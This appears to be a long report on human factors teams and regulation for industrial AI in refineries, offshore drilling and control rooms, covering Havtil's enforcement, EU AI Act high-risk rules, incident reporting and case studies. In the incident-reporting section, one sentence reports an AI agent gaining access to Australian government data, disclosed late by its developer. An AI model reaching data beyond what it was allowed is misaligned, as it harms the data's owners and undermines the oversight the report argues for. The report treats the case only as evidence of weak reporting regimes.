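The NRC notes that a series of small modifications can leave a control room with inconsistent displays and staff with too little training. Suppose that four updates each delay the adviser's warnings by 30 seconds. None seems to need a trial, but together they cut the operator's time to respond from 6 minutes to 4. The group should therefore compare each new version with the last version that crews tested, as well as with the previous one.

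A dispute between Havtil and Equinor shows what can happen when a company rolls out a system faster than it tests it. After an audit in 2022, Havtil ordered Equinor to draw up criteria for developing, testing and using Novos, an automated drilling system then installed on five facilities. According to Offshore's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning* (2026), Havtil later found that Equinor had installed Novos on more rigs or planned to, although its qualification had not advanced since the audit. Havtil called this a serious breach of the regulations. In December 2025 it ordered Equinor to show that Novos could meet the requirements before using it on any more facilities. Norway's rule on qualifying new technology also covers AI.

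Companies often plan to expand their use of AI after start-up. Aker BP's *Demonstrated the Future of Oil and Gas Operations* describes AI agents that will handle maintenance and planning from the first day at Yggdrasil, a North Sea development, and then spread to other parts of the operation. Each extension is a change that needs review, and a company can't review changes to systems it doesn't know it has. In November 2026, PetroTimes' *Na Uy thanh tra việc ứng dụng AI trong ngành dầu khí* reported Havtil's finding that many companies lacked a full overview of their AI, including AI inside suppliers' products. Others had registers of their AI, named people responsible for it and monitoring procedures. The register is the cheapest of these measures, and assigning responsibility and monitoring both depend on it.

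### Reporting AI incidents

A single plant sees few serious failures, so it also needs to learn from other plants. In 2025 the Norwegian petroleum industry had no way to do this for AI. There were no criteria for reporting AI incidents and no reports. Havtil also said that nobody had investigated an AI incident and that it had seen no systematic reporting inside companies.

The industry handles familiar hazards differently. Offshore Norge's *Classification and categorization of well control incidents and well integrity incidents* (2026) is the latest revision of a 2012 guideline that helps companies classify and report problems with wells. If an AI system misread the signs of such a problem, the company might report a well incident without recording AI's role. In its May 2025 letter to companies, *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)*, Havtil acknowledged that little was known about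 AI as a contributing cause.

The gap still appears to be open. In September 2025, Bergh (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety*, told other offshore regulators that there were no clear criteria and no investigated incidents. Participants at a Havtil workshop the following month discussed using AI to learn from ordinary incidents, but made no specific plans for further work. In a February 2026 presentation, Lootz asked whether companies could log errors in their AI, but the list of Havtil's current activities did not include reporting criteria. In April, Oilfield Technology's *DNV and Equinor introduce the Event Learning Taxonomy CLUE* described a new classification for incidents, which could help but isn't specific to AI. Havtil has since widened its inspections, which may uncover incidents but can't replace regular reporting.

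Lawmakers have gone further than the industry by requiring providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents under Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act. These include deaths, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy* explains that the harm can be indirect, so an operator's decision based on wrong advice may count. The deadline is normally 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for certain especially serious cases. A provider can send an incomplete report first and add the cause later.

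This reporting duty leaves out events that a plant's staff could learn from. For example, nobody has to report a false warning that an operator catches in time, because it causes no serious harm. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) also criticise the assumption in the draft guidelines that a single system causes each incident. In a power grid, several AI systems could react to the same false data and spread an outage, with no single system clearly to blame.

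Incident reporting is also unsettled among companies developing the most advanced AI. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* concludes that current rules do not reliably lead to reports, independent investigations or safety improvements across the industry. An OpenAI agent gained access to Australian government data in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. The government has agreed to consider compulsory reporting.

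Meanwhile, a plant can write its own criteria for reporting incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. The refinery could do the same by requiring a report whenever an operator acts on wrong advice, the automatic trip stops a dip that the adviser missed, or the model changes without notice. Infor's *AI popełniła poważny błąd* lists what an investigator may need to reconstruct: the data the AI received, its output, who saw it, how they interpreted it and what they did. The refinery should add the model version and any other automated systems that were active.

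Managers can easily discourage such reports. At the National Academies workshop, Cristina Banks warned that rewarding people for having no accidents can lead them to hide accidents. Participants at Havtil's workshop said that many companies were reluctant to share detailed incident data because of legal, competitive and security concerns. They suggested sharing the causes, consequences and remedies without the names. In the heavier crude example, the refinery could send other users of the adviser a two-sentence report saying that false warnings nearly tripled after a change of feed and that crews were ignoring half of the true ones within four weeks.

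## What do laws and standards require?

No law requires the refinery to send that report, and most of its team's other work is also voluntary. Some rules on overseeing industrial AI require a result, such as software that people can effectively oversee, while others require a process, such as human-centred design or testing before use. Very few specify who should do the work.

Under a rule about results, a supplier could have programmers alone design the oversight and still claim to comply, and the claim might stand until someone tested the system with a real crew. A rule about process at least produces records that an inspector can check. Only a rule about the team requires the project to include a human factors specialist or an operator.

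Standards such as ISO 11064-1 and IEC 63187 (for defence systems) bind a company only if a law or contract requires them. The table shows the main rules. In the European Union's AI Act, a "provider" develops a system and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" uses it.

| Rule | What it demands | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Process: measures to support staff's knowledge of AI | Providers and deployers of any AI system in the EU |
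| AI Act, Article 14 | Result: people can effectively oversee the system | Providers of high-risk systems in the EU, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Result: competent people with authority do the overseeing | Deployers of high-risk systems in the EU, from the same dates |
| Norway's Facilities Regulations, section 9 | Process: criteria and tests for new technology | Companies in the Norwegian petroleum industry |
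| US rule on nuclear control rooms | Result: a design that reflects state-of-the-art human factors principles | Applicants for reactor licences |
| The NRC's review model | Process and team | Nobody directly, because it is guidance for reviewers |
| ISO 9241-210 and IEC 63187 | Process | Nobody, without a law or contract |
| ISO 11064-1 | Process and, mostly as a recommendation, team | Nobody, without a law or contract |

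### When industrial AI counts as high-risk

Industrial AI can be high-risk under the AI Act if it is a safety component in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or the product itself, and EU law requires a third-party assessment of that product. For process plants, the relevant products include pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres.

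The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and redefined "safety component". A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only assists users, optimises performance or makes a service more efficient qualifies only if its failure would endanger health and safety.

In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on how to classify systems. They are not binding, but their examples are more specific than the Act. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* includes these:

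| AI system | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A pressure sensor in a water supply | Yes | It is a safety component |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Outage warnings for grid operators | No | It is one precaution among several, and the operator decides |
| Maintenance predictions for a gas pipeline | No | The existing safety systems work independently |
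| A patrol robot in a heating plant | No | It can detect problems but not intervene |

The outage-warning system closely resembles the refinery's adviser. The Commission reasons that a false warning does not cause an outage, but does not account for events the system misses, which matter more once operators rely on the warnings.

The draft is stricter about products. According to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a component can qualify because its false negatives endanger people, whatever purpose its provider intended. The July definition also covers dangerous failures and isn't limited to products, so a regulator or court could disagree with the Commission about the grid example.

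The draft also makes it harder for suppliers to avoid the high-risk class. Human oversight alone does not take a system out of that class, and neither does a contract clause that excludes high-risk uses if the supplier's marketing promotes them.

For infrastructure, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes that the draft also requires the authorities to have designated the deployer a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same model can therefore be high-risk at one power company and not at another. A deployer doesn't have to tell suppliers about its designation, but it can require high-risk compliance in its procurement documents.

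The refinery's advisory software is probably not high-risk under these tests, because oil refining isn't on the infrastructure list and the compressor keeps its automatic trip. The team should reassess this if the software is to close valves by itself. Software like Fadhili's at a European gas plant would be harder to classify. The provider could call it optimisation because it saves steam, but a failure that let poisonous hydrogen sulphide into the treated gas could endanger people.

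### The dates now in force

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The July amendment postponed them because standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply to infrastructure from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and to products from 2 August 2028, a delay of a year. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that lawmakers chose fixed dates, so companies should not expect more time if the standards are late again.

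The high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market at the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly. Once a supplier has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model, it can keep selling identical units. A plant could therefore install an unchanged 2027 product in 2030 without having to meet these rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

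The European Union has moved machinery to a list of products governed by sector rules, so Article 14 will not apply directly to AI in machines such as industrial robots. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### What providers and deployers must do

Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies, and it covers the refinery's adviser because it isn't limited to high-risk systems. It originally required companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since July, companies have only had to take measures that help staff develop this knowledge, taking account of their experience and the context of use. They don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A refinery that makes every crew pass a simulator test does much more than Article 4 requires.

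Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. The provider must build the necessary oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

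These provisions cover monitoring and intervention, but Article 14 contains no explicit test of whether an operator has time for either. A provider might also try to address automation bias with a paragraph in the manual, which would do little to help a busy operator.

Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and stop using the system and inform the provider if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This duty does not require employers to involve workers in the design. Unless other laws require more, a company could inform them a week before start-up.

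### Who designs the oversight

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifies who should design the oversight. The provider must identify the measures, and the deployer may organise its own resources to carry them out. A provider could meet these requirements without employing a human factors specialist or consulting operators, provided that people can oversee the finished system. The Act comes closest to describing a team in Article 95, under which voluntary codes of conduct can encourage diverse development teams and stakeholder participation.

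European standards may eventually be more specific. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to an October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only one standard for high-risk AI had appeared, covering providers' quality management. Standards for the other requirements, including human oversight, were still in development, so a design team can't yet cite one in an argument with a supplier.

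The July amendment helps companies that turn a bought-in system into a high-risk one and so become its provider. The original provider must give them technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not change the system into a high-risk one. An ordinary deployer like the refinery doesn't gain these rights, so it still needs to secure access in its contract.

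### Norway's petroleum rules

Norway's petroleum rules apply to AI, although regulators wrote them for technology in general. Havtil's *AI requires a holistic perspective* explains that most of the rules set the level of safety a company must reach and let the company choose how to reach it. Separate guidelines show how to comply, often by referring to standards. Torleif Husebø, Havtil's head of process integrity, thinks the regulations hold up well for AI but that the standards need more work.

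The most relevant rule is section 9 of the Facilities Regulations, which requires companies to qualify new technology. The criteria for doing so must be "representative of the relevant conditions of use", as quoted by Lootz and colleagues. This gives a human factors specialist a strong argument for a simulator trial, since the conditions in a driller's cabin include other alarms, phone calls and tired people. But section 9 doesn't say who should draw up the criteria or run the tests.

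Since 2015, the Norwegian rules have also defined risk as the consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about them. Limited experience with AI increases that uncertainty and therefore calls for more caution.

Companies in Norway are probably expected, but not strictly required, to use ISO 11064 for control rooms. Standards in the Norwegian system usually appear in the guidelines, and a company can normally either follow the recommended standard or document that another solution is equally safe. Johnsen and Park therefore probably overstate the duty when they write that Norway's management regulations mandate the use of ISO 11064.

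A regulator can use a letter to the industry, such as Havtil's *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* of May 2025, to explain how it will follow up existing rules, but the binding duties come from the regulations. Havtil can enforce these regulations, as it did when it restricted Equinor's use of Novos.

Havtil's staff have also described what they expect of companies. Lootz and colleagues expect them to assess people, technology and organisation together, take ownership of the risk, and involve and train employees. Husebø adds that AI experts alone are not enough to introduce AI in drilling. These statements come close to describing an interdisciplinary team, but they are advice, and a company could qualify its technology without following them.

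Lootz and colleagues expected offshore AI to count as high-risk under the AI Act because they understood critical infrastructure to include energy production, transport and distribution. The Commission's later draft makes that classification less likely for systems that only advise. The Act also won't bind companies in Norway until it is incorporated into the European Economic Area agreement and Norwegian law. Section 9 doesn't depend on the high-risk classification or on the Act taking effect in Norway, so for now it gives a Norwegian team more support than the Act does.

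### American nuclear rules

The US requirement that control rooms reflect state-of-the-art human factors principles is binding on the licence applicants it covers. The NRC's review model, including its detailed criteria for the team's members and authority, is guidance for the agency's own staff and not law, so applicants may propose other methods. An applicant that ignores the criteria would still have to convince the NRC that its design is acceptable, which gives the guidance more force than a voluntary standard has in a refinery.

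The newer Part 53 rules allow for reactors that may have no traditional control room, few operators on site, or enough automation to run by themselves. The NRC's March 2026 guidance on scaling reviews lists the human factors requirements that apply, including a concept of operations, function allocation, the use of operating experience and a staffing plan. None of the headings on the list mentions a design team.

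To fit a review to a particular reactor, reviewers first describe the plant and how people will run it, and choose what to focus on. They then decide which of the applicant's human factors activities to examine and which standards to use.

Management of the human factors programme, which includes the team, is one of the activities they consider, so they could decide not to examine the team at all. This would be reasonable for a simple reactor that natural physical processes keep safe, but riskier for a highly automated one whose few operators still have to notice a software failure.

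### A standard for defence systems

Defence systems raise similar problems, and IEC 63187 is meant to address them in a single safety framework. Inge, Potiron and colleagues (2025) explain in *Integration of Human Factors into Complex System Safety* that it covers human factors throughout a system's life. Engineers using it treat people as part of the system's architecture, not just as possible causes of failure. In December 2025 the standard was still a draft, with publication expected during 2026. A defence ministry should check which version is current before making it binding in a contract.

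### Does regulation change what companies do?

Johnsen and Park cite a 2015 finding by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) that rules requiring human factors work had a permanent effect on companies' willingness to consider human issues. A lasting effect matters because a manager's enthusiasm can disappear with a reorganisation. But companies that are more willing to consider human issues don't necessarily produce better designs, and Johnsen and Park don't report how large the effect was.

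Norway shows the limits of regulation. Its rules on qualifying technology were already in force when Lootz and colleagues found that human factors experts played only a small part in AI projects. In September 2025, Bergh reported that human factors criteria still received limited attention in technology development. One reason is that some developers don't know the rules. Another is probably that section 9 requires criteria and tests but lets companies decide whose knowledge goes into them. The HSE finding could still be true, since Norwegian projects might involve even fewer specialists without the rules.

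A company that wants to comply may also not know how, because ISO 9241-210 and ISO 11064 seldom name practical techniques. Johnsen and Park take this criticism from Leva and colleagues, who also made it in 2015.

The standards' generality has an advantage, because a document that prescribed the methods of 2000 might be of little use for machine learning today. But a law or contract that cites only these standards leaves much of the work undefined. The refinery could also require a safety-critical task analysis, IEC 62682 for alarms and IEC 63303 for screens in its contract. It would have to specify who carries them out, since a supplier could otherwise give the task analysis to a programmer who has never seen the control room.

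## Do such teams make a difference?

Few rules require a team of this kind, so most companies must decide for themselves whether one is worthwhile. For systems that affect safety it probably is, but nobody seems to have measured the size of the benefit. A team helps only if it produces a different design from the one engineers would have produced alone and operators perform better with that design. Case studies give some evidence that teams change designs, and control-room experiments give some evidence that design changes what operators do. None of the studies below covers every step from who was on the team to how safely the plant ran.

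### Automated drilling

*A Study of a Technological Development Process* (Sætren, Hogenboom and Laumann, 2016) gives the most detailed account of a project without such a team. An operating company, its main contractor and a subcontractor automated a drilling method that crews had run by hand, to reach oil that had been impossible to drill for. Their engineers built a model that used live data to plan the drilling, and the screen on which drillers would use it. The researchers interviewed seven people from the project for about an hour each and read its documents.

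The engineers took technical safety seriously, holding hazard studies, analysing how components might fail and testing the equipment thoroughly. When an interviewer asked whether the people in the hazard study had human factors skills, the interviewee replied, "If they had what?" The human factors work covered noise, lighting and walkways, but nobody analysed how the crew would operate the new technology.

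The project did involve some users. A driller attended an early safety workshop, and drillers helped write the procedures. But the subcontractor building the model did not attend the workshop, so the drillers' knowledge did not reach the people who most needed it. One interviewee recalled no guidance on usability except that the product should be commercial and user-friendly.

The new method sometimes required the opposite action from conventional drilling. A driller made a mistake by thinking in the old way, and another crew member opened a valve that shut the system down. Interviewees said the company could have lost the well through such incidents. The drillers had taken a three-day simulator course and the rest of the crew a two-day classroom course, both several months before drilling began. The screen showed no warning when someone entered unusual values.

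A task analysis might well have revealed the reversed actions, because the engineers knew that the method worked differently and the drillers knew what they would do by habit. But nobody ran the same project with a human factors specialist, so this is an inference. Saghafian and colleagues, citing the study, say that insufficient user involvement led to the evacuation of a platform and a shutdown of several months. Seven interviews after the event can support a plausible explanation of people's mistakes, but not such a definite claim about cause.

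Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen (2023) come closer to a comparison in *Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective*. They interviewed 27 professionals about two automated drilling projects, one of which also put robots on the drill floor. One project brought in users and specialists early, worked in short steps and revised the system after each round of feedback. The people involved reported good results. Elsewhere, human factors experts said they usually joined in the last 10% of a project, when it was too late to change anything fundamental.

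The successful project also had a flexible budget and no fixed-price contract, so it could pay to meet needs as it discovered them. It might therefore have done well with a different team. But a team that discovers new needs under a fixed price can do little about them, so a flexible budget and early involvement may help only in combination.

Some problems appeared across the interviews. Crews left automation unused, or switched it off, in situations it could have handled, partly because they didn't understand what it was doing. New systems brought new alarms, and integrating these with the existing ones wasn't always budgeted for. Some suppliers' staff thought that robots made training unnecessary. In an earlier project, a crew refused to use a pipe-handling robot that developers had built without enough user involvement, and the robot was sent back to shore. This example is more persuasive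 than most because the crew's refusal is an observable outcome, although attributing it to too little user involvement is still a matter of opinion.

### Four control centres

Johnsen, Kilskar and Fossum (2017), in *Missing focus on Human Factors*, reviewed four Norwegian oil and gas control centres while companies were still designing them. These are probably the four centres whose surveillance cameras were mentioned earlier. Each review brought together 6 to 26 people for two to four days, including managers, control-room users, designers, human factors experts, and specialists in safety, automation and telecommunications. They worked through a set of questions about the design and then ranked the problems together.

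The layouts and working environments were generally satisfactory. The problems concerned how operators would understand the process and how people would share the work. For example, screens from different suppliers were inconsistent, and the designers barely explored the operator's role as a safeguard. Only one of the four operating companies had a broad set of human factors experts on staff. Naming a human factors specialist doesn't guarantee that a company has the knowledge it needs. Another of the four named an outside consultant as its expert on thinking and organisation, but he clearly said he had no competence in those subjects, and the project didn't deal with them satisfactorily.

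In one project, the supplier had used no human factors experts, and its preliminary system did too little to help teams in different places share an understanding of the situation. Reviewers noticed this early enough to change the project, and experts and users joined the design. This is reasonable evidence that a mixed group can find in a few days what a supplier has missed, although the researchers didn't measure how operators performed with the finished system.

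A company will get little from such a team if it ignores the team's recommendations, and companies didn't always act on them. When the researchers looked at ten projects, including these four, participants in six gave priority to training crews in communication, teamwork and decision-making, but management hadn't introduced this training in any of the ten. Johnsen and colleagues did see some of their suggested measures carried out.

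### A ship's bridge that crews liked

The best-documented success is the Unified Bridge, which Rolls-Royce Marine, now part of Kongsberg Maritime, designed for ships that supply offshore installations. On a traditional bridge, each supplier installs its own panels, sometimes wherever there is space. Bjørneseth (2021), in *Sensemaking in Safety Critical and Complex Situations*, describes how researchers, engineers, industrial designers and ships' crews redesigned the consoles, levers, chair and software together.

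The researchers watched crews at sea and tracked the eye movements of experienced and novice users in a simulator. The designers made models first from paper and cardboard, and later from polystyrene and plastic. They also took 3D-printed levers to several ships, so that a few people in a focus group wouldn't determine the design for everyone.

Officers told the researchers that they were mostly happy with their existing bridges and called any complaint a "silly detail" or even a "luxury problem". Yet on one bridge, somebody had stuck a whiteboard magnet on the emergency-stop panel to show which pump was active. On others, crews had covered bright displays with notes and small cloths. The project would have missed much of this if it had relied on asking crews what they wanted. People who have adapted to a poor design may no longer notice it, which is the best argument in these cases for having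 a specialist as well as operators on the team.

The team moved controls for the wipers, searchlight and lanterns from separate panels to one touch screen, which left room near the officer for the controls that steer the ship. For *Chasing the end-user perspective in bridge design* (2019), Danielsen, Bjørneseth and Vik visited two ships that used the new bridge, interviewed eight officers and watched them work for three days on one ship and four on the other. The officers called the bridge "well arranged", and one said that none of them would like to go back to a conventional bridge. The researchers found very few improvised fixes.

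The officers also found faults:

- The chair was uncomfortable on a seven-hour watch, and its backrest broke in high seas on both ships.
- A display of the ship's tanks faced the wrong way, so officers had to rotate it in their heads.
- The rudder lever worked in the opposite direction to the other levers. Officers didn't use it, and one said he feared making a mistake.

The chair had its own development project, with regular feedback from experienced users, but they may never have sat in it for seven hours in a storm. User involvement can't replace testing under realistic conditions.

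The follow-up has other limits. Two of its three authors worked for the manufacturer. The officers who had helped with the design, or had worked closely with the manufacturer's engineers, were particularly positive. The researchers didn't measure errors or accidents, or compare the results with those from similar ships that had conventional bridges. Even so, Johnsen and Park cite the bridge for its user satisfaction and awards, and Ocean Autonomy's *When technology takes the night watch* presents it as human-centred design that works in practice. The often-repeated finding that crews don't want to go back comes largely from those eight officers.

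### An AI assistant that never reached the control room

The drilling projects and the ship's bridge involved conventional automation. The clearest case involving AI is Equinor's control-room assistant. Ludvigsen told Havtil's journal that operators tested it in a simulator, that its decisions were not reliable enough and that Equinor then ended the project.

The cancelled project can be seen as a success for the people who tested the assistant, because the company found the weakness before any crew had to cope with it on a live plant, and acted on the result. But Ludvigsen didn't say how many operators took part or what the assistant got wrong. Engineers might have found the same unreliability by running the model on recorded data. The operators would have mattered most if the advice looked reasonable to everyone except people who knew the process.

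A recent industrial AI system that succeeded because of such a team would be stronger evidence, but good examples are hard to find. Ludvigsen reports real savings from machine learning in maintenance but does not describe who designed the software. In TotalEnergies' pilot at Port Arthur, people who knew the work helped to judge the models. This comes closer, but the pilot was small and did not compare the team with a different kind of team.

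### What the control-room experiments measured

Experiments can show more clearly what difference a design makes. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) asked 92 volunteers, most of them final-year chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 possible alarms. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23. Each person had an hour of training and then an hour to deal with three faults.

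| Group | Alarms | Procedures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No priorities | On paper |
| 2 | Colours show priority | On paper |
| 3 | Colours show priority | On screen |
| 4 | Colours show priority | On screen, with AI advice |

Participants' ratings of the designs differed only slightly, but their behaviour differed more. Group 2 rated its procedures a little higher than the other groups rated theirs, even though Group 2's were on paper. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper, reports that people without alarm priorities took longer to react and respond. They also opened more screens than they needed and sometimes followed the wrong procedure, because they couldn't tell which alarm was critical. A team that relied only on people's opinions of the designs would have missed most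 of the effect.

The groups were small. An experiment with 23 people in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider large. It could easily miss a moderate but useful improvement, and a slight difference in ratings may be due to chance.

The AI advice had mixed effects. Many people in Group 4 preferred the ordinary procedures on the screen and turned to the AI only when time was short. Some tried to follow both at once, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI. A data scientist who tested only the advice would not have seen this problem, since it arose when people used the advice and the procedures together.

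In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) compared people working with and without the AI advice, in a study of 47 participants on the same kind of simulated plant. The advice significantly improved performance and reduced workload, but it may also have reduced situation awareness and encouraged people to rely on it too much. The paper also cites an earlier trial of decision support for nuclear operators, with 32 graduate students as participants. Errors and decision time each fell by 25%, and decision accuracy rose by 18%.

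An engineer could rightly read these results as a reason to install the AI, and a human factors specialist could rightly read them as a warning about what happens when it fails. If only one of them chose the measures, the company would learn only half of the result. This supports having both on the team, but only indirectly, because the experiments compared designs rather than the teams that made them.

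They also show that expertise and testing don't guarantee a good design. The researchers had run a usability test and improved the screens before the main study. After one participant pressed the emergency shutdown button by mistake, the researchers made the button blue. The button for closing the window was also blue, and another participant then shut down the plant while trying to close the window.

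### How strong is the evidence?

The cases give good reason to believe that mixed groups find problems that engineers miss. They provide much less evidence of how many problems these groups find, how serious the problems are, or how often a company would have found them anyway.

The main weakness of the evidence is the lack of comparisons. The nine petroleum articles that Saghafian and colleagues reviewed, from a pool of 378 publications mostly about transport, give hardly any figures for the effect of particular design measures. Edmonds' pairs of similar projects, described earlier, are about as close as the process industry comes to a comparison, but the late projects in those pairs had also resisted human factors work.

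A proper trial would be expensive. Researchers would have to give the same task to many design teams, some with operators and human factors specialists and some without, and then test every design with crews who didn't know which team had made it. Because the sample size is the number of teams, detecting even a large difference would take about 23 of each kind, and no company will build 46 versions of a control room. Saghafian and colleagues suggest simulating the design process with and without a given measure, which would be more practical. A study could also use short design tasks and prototypes, though its results would apply less well to real projects, where budgets and deadlines affect the outcome.

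Many cases enter the literature because something went wrong. *The contribution of ship bridge design to maritime accidents* reviews 28 accidents in which investigators had identified the design of the bridge or its equipment as a contributing factor. The common problem was that the people who designed, bought and installed the equipment didn't understand the navigator's work well enough. Such cases are useful for learning what to avoid, but estimating the effect of design would also require looking at ships that had no accidents. If nine ships in ten had poorly designed bridges, most accidents would happen on such ships even if design made no difference.

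Figures for "human error" indicate how much room there may be for improvement, but not how much of that improvement a better team would achieve. Bjørneseth cites a range of 75–96% for maritime accidents, and Johnsen and colleagues put human factors among the causes of 40–90% of accidents, depending on the industry. Ranges this wide suggest that investigators count in different ways.

Researchers have measured more in two related fields, but their results are hard to transfer to these teams. Studies of participatory ergonomics, in which workers help to redesign their own jobs, mostly look at pain, injuries and sick leave. A programme that reduces back pain may do nothing to help workers notice a faulty sensor. Meta-analyses of teams with mixed expertise tend to find a small positive average link with performance. However, they cover many kinds of work, so the average may not hold for a team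 that includes an operator and a human factors specialist.

Most of the authors also have a professional stake, because human factors researchers are likely to believe in their field, and their profession benefits from findings that projects need more of it. The Norwegian studies come from a small group of people. Johnsen co-wrote the control-centre review, the 2023 drilling study, the petroleum review and the paper with Park, and co-edited *Safety by Design*, a handbook on human-centred approaches to AI and automation. Bjørneseth helped create and evaluate the Unified Bridge, and later helped promote its lessons. Their findings may still be right, and they report unfavourable details such as the broken chairs, but agreement among Johnsen's five publications isn't independent confirmation. Suppliers have a stake too, usually in the opposite direction, and tend to publish the performance of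 their models without the experience of the crews.

Finally, much of the evidence concerns automation that does not change after installation. The findings on confusing screens, too many alarms and untrained crews should transfer well to AI, where these problems will be at least as common. But the cases contain almost no evidence about model drift, retraining or biased data. For those problems, the argument for a mixed team rests on who has the necessary knowledge, because nobody has yet compared the results of mixed teams with those of other teams.

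### Is the work worth its cost?

Supporters of early human factors work usually argue that late changes cost more than early ones, and that accidents cost even more. Both are true in general, but the cases contain few figures.

In the 2016 drilling study, the project had to correct errors and improve usability after the system was already in operation. Sætren and colleagues conclude that this probably cost significantly more than early changes would have. They base this on other research showing that changes become more expensive in each phase, and do not compare the project's own costs. When asked about knowing the offshore working conditions beforehand, one developer they interviewed said it would probably have made the route to the project's goals considerably shorter.

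Johnsen and Park acknowledge that development cost is a common objection and respond by pointing to two disasters, Deepwater Horizon and the crashes of the Boeing 737 Max. Johnsen and colleagues, citing a 2016 newspaper report, put the cost of Deepwater Horizon at more than USD 61.6 billion. Any design team would cost little by comparison, but its benefit also depends on how likely it is to prevent a disaster, which the figure does not measure.

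Suppose the refinery's team costs USD 300,000 more than a project run by engineers alone. If a compressor trip costs USD 100,000 in lost production, the extra work pays for itself once it prevents three trips that the engineers' own version of the adviser would not have prevented. If the goal is instead to avoid an accident that would cost USD 500 million, the team needs to reduce the chance of one by only 0.06 percentage points. That may well be achievable, but the refinery could never confirm it from its own records. A manager who has to justify the budget should therefore start with trips, rework and training time, which the refinery can count, and treat the lower risk of a rare disaster as an additional reason.

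The work can be expensive. Bjørneseth calls the development of the Unified Bridge challenging and costly. Consoles, levers and chairs cost a lot to produce in small numbers. Approval also took a long time, because the classification society, which has to approve a ship before it may sail, saw the highly integrated touch screen as a risk. This was partly because the product was the first of its kind. But the delay also resulted partly from the team's effort to solve the crews' problems, since they had chosen the integrated screen to clear the consoles. A refinery that adds a warning to an existing screen does not face comparable costs or delays.

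The reviews of the four control centres were at the cheaper end, taking between 12 person-days (6 people for two days) and 104 person-days (26 people for four days). Preparation and any fixes to the design would add to this. Even the larger figure is modest for a project that costs millions, and Johnsen and colleagues describe early checks by outside experts as an inexpensive way to ensure that a project follows human factors principles.

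### When a lighter arrangement is enough

Not every AI tool needs such a team. Equinor has more than 150 AI tools in its register, and many employees use language models for translation and presentations. If each of these required a task analysis and a simulator trial, the specialists would have little time left to work on control rooms.

A lighter arrangement is reasonable when most of the following are true:

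- A wrong output can't contribute to an accident, because independent equipment protects the plant.
- Someone has enough time to check the output and would normally do so.
- The tool adds nothing to the console during an upset.
- Nobody loses a colleague, a skill or an important source of information because of it.
- The plant can switch it off without difficulty.

The table suggests how much work might be proportionate. These are judgements, and a company should adjust them to its own risks.

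| Use of AI | Who takes part | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Translating or drafting office documents | The buyer and a few users | Try it for a week and name a contact for complaints |
| Predicting wear in a machine weeks ahead | A technician, a process engineer and a data scientist | Compare predictions with past repairs; ask a human factors specialist to review the alerts for a day |
| Adding information to a control-room screen | The same people, with two operators and the specialist | A review of two to four days and a short test with other operators |
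| Warnings that leave minutes to act | The core team and the others it needs | The full sequence, including a simulator trial |
| Software that acts on the process | The full team, with power to stop the work | The full sequence, hold points and continued monitoring |

A measurable requirement can do much to ensure that a simple function is usable. Ocean Autonomy gives the example that 95% of qualified navigators must be able to activate a function within 30 seconds after an hour's training. This is easier to test than a promise that the product will be "intuitive", and a buyer can put it in a contract. As in the refinery's simulator trial, a perfect result from a few people does not rule out failures. After ten successes out of ten, the true success rate could still be as low as about 74%, and showing with 95% confidence that it is at least 95% would take 59 successes in a row. For a low-risk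 function, though, a test with ten people may be enough.

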